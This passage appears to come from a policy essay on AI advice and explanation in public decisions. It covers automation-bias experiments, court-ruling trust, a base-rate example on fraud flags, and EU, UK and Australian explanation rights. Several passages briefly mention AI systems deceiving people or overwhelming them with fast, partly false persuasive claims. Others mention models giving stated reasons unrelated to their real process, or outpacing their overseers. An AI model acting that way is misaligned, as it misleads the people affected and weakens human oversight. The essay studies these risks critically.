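How far these findings apply to language models is uncertain. Mazes and short reviews have clear right answers, and the explanations in such experiments are much shorter than the pages of argument a language model can write. Research on government AI often ignores such differences. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers on public administration and found that 41% drew broader conclusions than the systems they studied could support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but the size of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

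### Officers and targeting advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to military advice. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and said whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

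People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after the algorithm's advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people with a little knowledge. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but they combine switches to right and wrong answers, so they measure how easily each group was influenced rather than how well it judged. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised switching by less than two percentage points.

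In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which careful participants could see the right answer for themselves. When the AI advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to it, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while this distinction made little difference to the public's answers.

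Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but the two groups also took the survey three years apart, and the cadets had volunteered.

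Kahn and colleagues probably overcount how often people rejected correct advice. They report that both groups did so in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion to algorithms was far more common than automation bias. But only about half of the trials offered correct advice, so people would have had to reject it roughly nine times in ten. The count probably includes many cases in which people had already given the right answer and kept it.

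Other experiments suggest that national security staff can be wary of advice. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes one in which 70 professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on an algorithm than 301 laypeople did. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, so their reluctance was not specific to algorithms.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the study that bears most directly on explanations in targeting. It used Israeli military personnel (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). According to the abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), 2,015 participants used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system,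 especially if many civilians were likely to die. Giving them more detailed information eliminated this gap.

The abstract calls the aversion a finding "contrary to widespread fears of automation bias" and says that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But comparing AI with human advice shows only which one people prefer, and they could still be checking either too little. Closing the gap with explanations is an improvement only if participants should have approved the strikes they newly approved. Reluctance to kill many civilians on an AI's recommendation might be a mistake in some cases and good judgement in others. Shereshevsky also warns against relying too heavily on a single study, and participants in an experiment are not under fire or working through a queue of real targets.

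AI advice sometimes seems to make no difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The trainees controlled a simulated gun and had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those of an object-recognition system, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels did not detectably improve or worsen the trainees' decisions, although with so few participants the study could have missed a small effect.

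Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes. That was reasonable, since anyone could see whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera. An officer who receives a name that a system picked from thousands of phone records has nothing comparable to look at.

Surveys of senior officers measure their trust in AI rather than test their decisions. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in AI systems used in an imagined war. He varied nine features of each system and its use, including precision, purpose, human control, resulting casualties and governing rules. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for a moderately precise system and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules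 governed it.

The survey did not include an explanation among its nine features, so it cannot show whether officers would value one. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argued that officers can approve systems they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. A superior may later ask officers why they believed a system's advice when they had not believed it.

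### Trust in court rulings

Members of the public usually encounter AI advice only after an official has acted on it. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin on how people react to such decisions. In the experiment, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

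Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 when they were told how the AI worked and 4.33 when they were told how it had reached the recommendation.

Both explanations were only a few paragraphs long, but their effects were large. A general description of the technology reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for an account of how the AI reached its recommendation, even though only the second could help a litigant find a mistake in her own case. In the study, feeling respected was the strongest link between explanation and trust, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship. People seem to have responded at least as much to the court's courtesy in explaining as to the content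 of the explanation.

Courtesy is valuable in its own right, and someone who understands a correct ruling may avoid the cost of a hopeless appeal. But greater acceptance of a ruling doesn't show that it was justified. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half of all losing parties appeal. A higher court then reviews 50 of the wrong rulings. If explanations cut the appeal rate to 40% for correct and wrong rulings alike, the first court would see 100 fewer appeals and better survey results, but the higher court would review only 40 of the wrong rulings, and ten more people would live with a mistake.

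An explanation that helped people judge a ruling would reduce appeals against correct rulings and increase appeals against wrong ones, because it would show people where the mistake was. To test for this, researchers would have to give some participants rulings with a real error, such as a finding that the litigant missed a deadline they had met, and see whether the explanation helped them notice it. According to the release, the Dublin experiment varied the explanation but not whether the ruling was correct. Participants also only imagined the ruling, and someone about to lose a home or custody of a child might be harder to reassure.

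### Persuasion and justification

Reassuring text now takes little effort to produce, and AI is very good at writing it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI system or a human who argued for it.

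The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

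The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and they made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so the systems made a claim about every 23 seconds, far too fast for anyone to check. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI.

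Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. How convinced these people felt was therefore very poor evidence that what they had read was accurate.

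The participants were members of the public online, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade them. An official with the case file and a sceptical colleague to consult might be harder to persuade, and an advisory system is not normally told to do so. But a long recommendation packed with facts has the same feature that seems to have made the AI systems persuasive, whatever its purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people they contacted again five to ten months later, but an official may sign an order the same day, before the effect has worn off.

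Persuading people is therefore different from justifying a decision to them. An evacuation order may be justified even if the shop owner never accepts the governor's reasons for it, and a fluent explanation of a bad order might satisfy the whole town without justifying it.

An agency can test how its explanations affect officials' decisions. It could mix recommendations that it knows to be right or wrong into their work and attach explanations to half of each kind. A supervisor would stop any mistake before it reached a claimant. If officials accepted more of the right recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones when explanations were attached, the explanations would be improving their judgement. If they accepted more of both, the agency would do better to cut each explanation to a few claims that an official has time to check.

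## Whether a good track record can take the place of reasons

An agency might prefer to ignore a model's explanations and check how often its advice has been right, because the stated reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept bad advice. People already rely on many things they don't understand because they have worked before. Whether a government may do the same depends largely on how it uses the advice.

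### The case for reliability

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex London used both drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue against putting explanations ahead of accuracy. Medicine's theories about why treatments work are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible mechanism is weaker evidence than a well-run trial. London wants regulators to limit an AI system to specific tasks on which its accuracy has been tested, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition.

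Insisting on an explanation can also do harm. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with a tumour, an opaque model misses 30 tumours and a readable one misses 50. A hospital that chooses the readable model misses 20 more tumours, and few of those 20 patients would prefer that choice. The loss of accuracy isn't always so large. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues used a model that doctors could read to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying, and it did about as well as the opaque models they compared it with. An agency should ask its supplier to measure the difference in accuracy before accepting that an accurate system has to be opaque.

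John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics ask more of machines than of people. People's accounts of their own motives are unreliable too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Their explanations would have failed the hint test that researchers now give to language models. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that AI should offer the kind of explanation people give each other, in terms of aims and evidence, and that no human could give a full account of their own inner workings.

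*The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026) notes that judges are open to the same objection, because they may have reached a decision in some other way and written their reasons afterwards. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Cox (2026) add that judges find it especially hard to explain themselves when they are unsure what they ought to do.

Officials aren't allowed to justify a decision by citing their track record. A benefits officer whose refusals have nearly always survived appeal over thirty years still can't write to a claimant, "I refused your claim, and I am usually right." She has to name a rule and some facts, and the claimant can dispute both. She may be mistaken about what led her to refuse, but a tribunal can still test the reasons she gave. A government that accepted "the system is usually right" as a justification would hold machines to a lower standard than its own staff.

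Trust in experts also depends on more than their results. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that people rely on pilots, engineers and infrastructure they barely understand, and argues that institutions must keep people who can answer for the work they delegate. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can get a second opinion, and a medical board can question the surgeon and take away her licence. Legislatures have similar checks when they delegate to central banks. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this delegation works because a legislature can monitor the bank, assess its performance and take the power back. It warns that the same arrangement may fail with AI systems that understand their overseers far better than the overseers understand them. An ordinary fraud-scoring system is far less capable than that,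 but an office that relies on one still needs someone who keeps its track record and has the authority to switch it off.

### Treating AI systems as handlers treat dogs

Armies have long trusted animals without fully understanding them. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI systems as a handler treats a combat dog. The handler needs to know from long acquaintance what the dog does well and what is likely to make it misbehave, but he doesn't need to know exactly why it does what it does. Wood observes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do.

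The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found that people who speak of trust may mean that someone is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. Wood thinks testing could show that an opaque targeting system has three of these qualities. It is capable if it finds targets and reliable if it keeps finding them under many conditions. It is ethical, loosely speaking, if it always holds back when a target is unclear or many civilians are nearby. It is doubtful that a machine could be sincere. These qualities can also conflict, since building in more restraint may make a system strike less often.

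Under the proposal, soldiers who handle an AI system would have demanding duties. They would work with the system while developers were still training it, learn what data it used, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would be responsible for whatever it did, and would have to halt a strike if they thought the system too dangerous to civilians. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood accepts that explanations could help an experienced handler, but warns that they could also give a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts.

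Wood also explains where the comparison with dogs fails. A fault in networked software can spread to every vehicle or aircraft that runs it, whereas one dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs. An AI system may also keep repeating an error because its training data was bad or poisoned, while a dog may err because something frightened it. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines meant to be expendable. One member of a bomb disposal team ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

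Software may change too quickly for anyone to become familiar with it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. Unlike a dog, a model can change overnight, so a user's instincts about it could be out of date right after an update.

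Those instincts also depend on the information available. In an example from Wood and Rebera, a guard can dismiss a system's warning about a person because the video shows no weapon. A handler who has only a set of coordinates may have nothing more than a feeling to go on. An army could test how reliable such feelings are by planting errors in training exercises.

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug-detection dog's good performance in a training or certification programme can be reason enough to trust its alert. Such an alert lets police search a truck, but it would not be enough on its own to convict the driver.

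### The case for reasons

Unlike a patient who can refuse lithium, a benefits claimant can't choose a different benefits office. Many political philosophers think that power people can't opt out of has to be justified to them. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. Jürgen Habermas, as Henselmans and colleagues summarise him, distinguished a justification that someone works out alone from one addressed to the people affected, who can argue back. Rainer Forst thinks people have a basic moral right to such a justification. These theories mostly concern constitutions and general rules, so none of them directly settles whether a claimant should get a letter explaining her fraud score.

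Seth Lazar thinks that those who exercise political power must pursue the right ends, follow the right procedures and have the authority to act. A record of accuracy is relevant mainly to the ends. A vigilante who had only ever punished guilty people would still have no right to punish anyone. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that research on automated decisions has concentrated on fairness and neglected the question of who is entitled to make them. They add that theorists who do raise this question often confuse legitimacy with other things, including public acceptance. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* likewise separates the question of whether an institution should use such a system at all from the question of how the system treats different groups.

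Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that people who live under powerful institutions have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests to those who make decisions about them. A claimant needs to know the rules beforehand so that she keeps her receipts and reports a lodger's rent. If the office refuses her claim, she needs to know why so that she can correct a mistake or contest the refusal. Telling her that the system is right 95% of the time doesn't help her prepare a claim or respond to a refusal.

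In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues that AI doesn't relieve courts and agencies of the duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, though it can make the duty harder to meet. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority's algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality, and the civil servants who reviewed flagged claims weren't told why the claims had been flagged. A reviewer who isn't told why doesn't know what to look for, so she can either check the whole claim, which takes time, or treat the flag itself as evidence.

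A duty to give reasons also has a weakness, because AI can now write them so easily. The economist James Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications without better decisions, and would rather hold agencies accountable for outcomes. He is right that a well-written justification proves little. But outcomes usually become clear late and as totals, and a fall in fraud losses doesn't explain why one family lost its benefits. Agencies also choose which outcomes to count. An office that reported the money it recovered, but not the honest families it had accused, could look successful for years.

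### What 670 flags would justify

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 200 of the claims are fraudulent. A system catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, or about 27%. The share is low because there are 49 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, so even a 5% error rate among them produces 490 false flags. Calculating with odds gives the same answer. Before a claim is flagged, the odds of fraud are 1 to 49. A fraudulent claim is 18 times as likely as an honest one to be flagged (90% divided by 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 49, or 18 chances in 67.

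The supplier could truthfully advertise this system as 94.9% accurate, because it classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

The record does justify a closer look at the flagged claims. If the office has enough staff to check 670 claims, it would find about 13 frauds by picking claims at random and 180 by checking the flagged ones. An honest claimant loses little if an officer reads her bank statements while her payments continue.

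The record does not justify a penalty, because stopping the benefits of everyone the system flagged would punish 490 honest people along with the 180 frauds. Suspending payments until a family proves its innocence also turns a check into a penalty, even if the office doesn't call it one. The Dutch authority went further. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes an anti-fraud policy that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients as deliberate frauds and drove many parents into financial and emotional destitution.

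If engineers improve the system until 95% of its flags are correct, and it still catches 180 frauds, it will wrongly flag about nine honest people, or fewer than one in 1,000 instead of one in 20. Even then, a flag alone would not be enough to justify a penalty.

Legal philosophers have long argued over cases like this. In one, organisers know that 950 of the 1,000 people at a show climbed the fence without paying, and they sue a spectator chosen at random. There is a 95% chance that he owes them money, yet most people think he should win. Judith Thomson argued that the organisers lack evidence with the right causal connection to what he did, such as a photograph of him climbing the fence. A fraud flag based on a claimant's address is like the crowd figure, while one based on wages she never declared is more like the photograph, because her job put the money in her account. The officer can't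 tell which kind of flag it is without knowing what it is based on.

The totals also don't show who suffers from the errors. Suppose 1,000 of the honest claimants have dual nationality and the system wrongly flags 200 of them, or 20%, while it wrongly flags 290 of the other 8,800, or 3.3%. The numbers in the table would stay the same, so the office would discover the difference only by breaking down its results by nationality.

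Even the system's 90% catch rate is hard to establish. Investigating the flagged claims reveals the 180 frauds the system caught but not the 20 it missed. To estimate how many it missed, the office has to investigate some of the 9,330 claims the system passed, but a random sample of 500 would contain only about one fraud. An office that has never taken such a sample doesn't know what share of frauds its system catches.

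### Testing a weapon whose method is unknown

Unlike a wrongly stopped benefit, which an office can repay, a military strike can't be undone. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), the retired Royal Air Force lawyer William Boothby asks whether good test results are enough to justify fielding a system if nobody knows how it turns its inputs into outputs. He worries that the system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later produce disastrous answers.

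Caruana and colleagues describe a 1990s project in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma patients in the records were less likely to die because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Tests on those records would have confirmed the rule, but a hospital that followed it would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. The researchers noticed the rule because they could read that model. They gave up their neural network, which was more accurate, because they feared it had learned the same thing.

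A trial in which doctors acted on the model's advice might also have exposed the mistake, but by harming patients. London's comparison with drugs needs care because a drug trial shows what happens when people take the drug, while a test on old records shows only how well a model predicts what happened when nobody was using it.

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a minimum level for each use, which would guide the legal review of each weapon. Testers would have to reproduce the kinds of data and tasks the system will handle in service. They would also need a complete list of what could make it go wrong, including bias, enemy hacking and deception by the AI itself. It is hard to see how they could know the list was complete for a system they didn't understand. Boothby accepts that people make mistakes too, but he thinks others can usually identify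 a human error and learn from it, which may be impossible when the error comes from an opaque system.

Showing that failures are rare also takes many trials. If a system has probability *p* of failing in each trial, it will pass *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails less than about once in 100 uses. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 uses would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. An army could run that many in a simulator, but the results would apply to real operations only as far as the simulator represents them accurately.

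The calculation also assumes that real use will resemble the trials, and an enemy will try to make sure it doesn't. If a certain paint pattern makes the system mistake a missile launcher for an ambulance, the enemy has good reason to paint all its launchers that way. A failure that occurred once in 10,000 trials could then occur every day.

Conditions can change even when there is no enemy. If fraud in the benefits example fell from 200 claims to 50 while the system's error rates stayed the same, only 45 of about 543 flags would be correct, or 8%. Somebody has to notice such a change, and a long run of good advice may make people less able to do so. The law professor Thomas Smith discusses advice that is better than the official's own judgement in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). He argues that deferring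 to such advice is often rational in each case but may gradually erode the abilities that human control depends on. He sees a particular danger in institutions that demand a justification only from those who depart from a recommendation. An agency could partly correct for that by also asking officials to justify a random sample of the recommendations they accepted.

For some decisions there is no relevant record. Boothby suggests that using AI in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon may require complete confidence, which no finite number of tests can provide. The governor with the flood model could face a milder version of this problem if the river were about to rise higher than it had in sixty years of records. She would then most need her engineers' explanation, because it would matter a great deal whether the model calculated how water moves down the valley or had only learned patterns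 from smaller floods.

Test results are strongest for a narrow task in stable conditions, where operators can see a failure and stop the system. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is a fairly good candidate for relying on test results, because a navy can test it many times against target drones and see whether it hits them. A system that picks out fighters in a city from their phone records is a poor candidate, because an army may never learn whether a man it killed was a fighter, and it can't build a track record without that information.

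### Choices that accuracy does not settle

Someone also has to decide how readily the fraud system should flag a claim. Suppose a stricter setting would catch 120 frauds and wrongly flag 98 honest people, so that 55% of its flags were correct, compared with 27% at the looser setting. The looser setting catches 60 more frauds, but the office has to investigate 392 more honest people, between six and seven for each extra fraud. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the frauds cost, how intrusive the investigations are, and how far a government should trouble honest people to catch dishonest ones. Testing can measure how many frauds and honest people each setting flags, but it can't determine which setting is right. If the supplier chooses the setting, a private company has made a decision that a minister should have to defend.

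Wood and Rebera point out that a targeting system may correctly identify combatants whom soldiers can lawfully attack but miss reasons why they perhaps shouldn't. George Orwell described such a reason from the Spanish Civil War, when he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, so a test that counted attacks on lawful targets would have recorded Orwell's restraint as a failure. An army that values such restraint has to say so before anyone designs the test.

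## Explanations owed to the person a decision affects

Someone who has lost a benefit or been refused a permit needs to know what in the decision to dispute. Administrative law in many countries already requires public bodies to give reasons, whether or not they used AI to decide. Data protection and AI laws add rights, most of which depend on how much of the decision was automated.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

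The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what that phrase requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy.

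The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain its assessment to the woman it had assessed. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her any more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score showing very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

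Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK in October 2019. Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert said it should disclose her personal data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

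The CJEU held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, without going through the expert's list item by item. The agency had to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she could understand which data it had used and how. A system's complexity does not excuse anyone from this duty.

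Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, nor would a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise or intelligible. The court reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR rights to give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. If CK had received a formula with forty coefficients, she still would not have known whether to dispute her address, her age or something else.

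### What an adequate answer might contain

The judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. The welfare office with the fraud score could give one. Suppose the office now suspends payments automatically when a score passes 50, and the claimant has scored 60. An adequate letter might tell her that the system used only her income and address, and that a typical value for either would have kept her payments going. She could then check that the office had the right address and ask why her address should affect her benefit.

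A letter that mentioned only her income would probably fail the court's test, because she could not learn from it which of her data the system had used. The judgment therefore makes it harder for an office to conceal an embarrassing factor by citing only a harmless one.

The word "actually" also matters for offices that use language models to write their letters. If a model's stated reasons for a fraud score had nothing to do with the score, a letter based on them would fail the test, however easy it was to read. CK's case raised a similar problem, because the score she received did not match the refusal. The CJEU held that if the agency had really used a different profile, it had to explain how it arrived at that profile.

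CK's ability to check the explanation is more limited. The Vienna court had worried that a company could send people false information if they could not verify it. The CJEU answered that people can check whether their own data are correct, but it did not give CK a right to see other people's scores to test the formula. Any deeper check falls mainly to regulators and courts. That is a reasonable way to protect other people's privacy, but it depends on somebody complaining. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for as long as CK did, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after she won in the Austrian court.

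A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a country can't decide the result of that weighing in advance.

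An agency that bought its system from a supplier still owes the claimant an explanation, even if the supplier won't disclose the information needed to give one. The agency would be wise to secure access to that information before signing the contract.

### Why a credit case applies to public bodies

The GDPR places these duties on the "controller", defined as whoever decides why and how to process personal data, expressly including public authorities. The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A family challenging an automated benefits decision in France or Poland could therefore rely on CK's case. Police and prosecutors mostly fall under a separate EU directive, and countries can restrict the right by legislation where necessary and proportionate.

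A ministry would probably struggle to show that it owes claimants less explanation than a company owes its customers. Companies usually automate decisions on the basis of a contract or the customer's consent, and the GDPR then expressly gives the customer a right to human intervention and a right to contest the result. Public bodies usually rely on a statute that authorises the automation, and the GDPR leaves it to that statute to provide suitable safeguards. The ministry could argue that this difference reduces its duty to explain, since the CJEU tied the explanation to the right to contest. But the right to information covers automated decisions on any of these grounds, and the GDPR's preamble lists an explanation among the safeguards that should apply "in any case".

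A much larger limit is that the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, though the CJEU read that phrase broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A decision might fall within that reading if an official signs whatever the system recommends, but probably not if the official studies the file and sometimes disagrees.

This gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that it matters commercially whether a credit score counts as a decision or only a recommendation. It considers whether credit agencies could have staff review the scores, but warns that the extra steps might make the business unviable. A public body that already employs caseworkers could add such a review more cheaply. Claimants would gain a real safeguard if the caseworkers had time to find mistakes, but otherwise they might lose their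 explanation and get only a caseworker's signature.

### When a person makes the decision

The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. Article 86, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists these systems, which include tools for assessing eligibility for public benefits, credit and asylum, but Article 86 excludes those used in critical infrastructure. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

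That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The wording does not require the system to have acted alone, so a benefits officer who spent an hour on the file and gave some weight to the system's score would still have to explain what the score contributed.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on automated decisions, expects the article to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. But it matters most for decisions that a human makes with AI advice, where the GDPR helps least. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC calls for explanations good enough for people to challenge a decision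 effectively. Article 86 does not explicitly set that standard, so courts may have to.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, including the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. The rules now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027.

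A claimant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which exists whether or not the other rules apply. An agency could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule takes effect, especially since that rule exempts some of the listed systems. It is probably safer for a claimant to plan around the agency's reading and not rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

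The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called this treatment of older systems "a loophole", as reported in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. A welfare office that installed its system in 2025 and did not significantly change the design might not have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation until August 2030.

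The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 86. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of its own version of the GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article does not specify how detailed the information must be. British courts may take the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment into account, but it does not bind them because it came after Brexit.

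Suppose two British claimants receive the same fraud score and lose the same benefit. In one office the system stops the payment itself, while in the other an officer reads the file for ten minutes, gives the score some weight and agrees. Under Article 22C, the first claimant has all four safeguards and the second has none, even if she would have kept her benefit without the score. She may have a right to reasons under the benefits legislation, and she can request the personal data the office holds about her. But English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and she may never learn that the office used a score.

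Much therefore depends on what counts as meaningful involvement. Under the new rules, anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. An officer who accepts nearly every recommendation might be checking carefully or hardly at all, and a claimant can't tell which from her letter.

Australia has chosen a broader but less detailed duty, which takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will apply to organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect people, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. These organisations will have to identify in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information and the kinds of decision involved.

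| Law | Does it cover a decision in which a human was meaningfully involved? | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Usually not, unless the decision draws strongly on an automated score | How the system used their data to reach the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | No | Information about the decision, with a right to contest it |
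| Australian Privacy Act | Yes, if the program's work was closely enough related to the decision | The general kinds of data and decisions, from a published policy |

An Australian claimant could read the policy and learn that her agency uses a program to assess claims like hers. It would not include what the program concluded about her or why. To learn that, she would still need the ordinary right to request reasons, which Australian law gives people affected by many federal decisions. The duty may be more useful to journalists and legal advice centres, who can look for programs the public did not know about.

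### Automated vetting in South Africa

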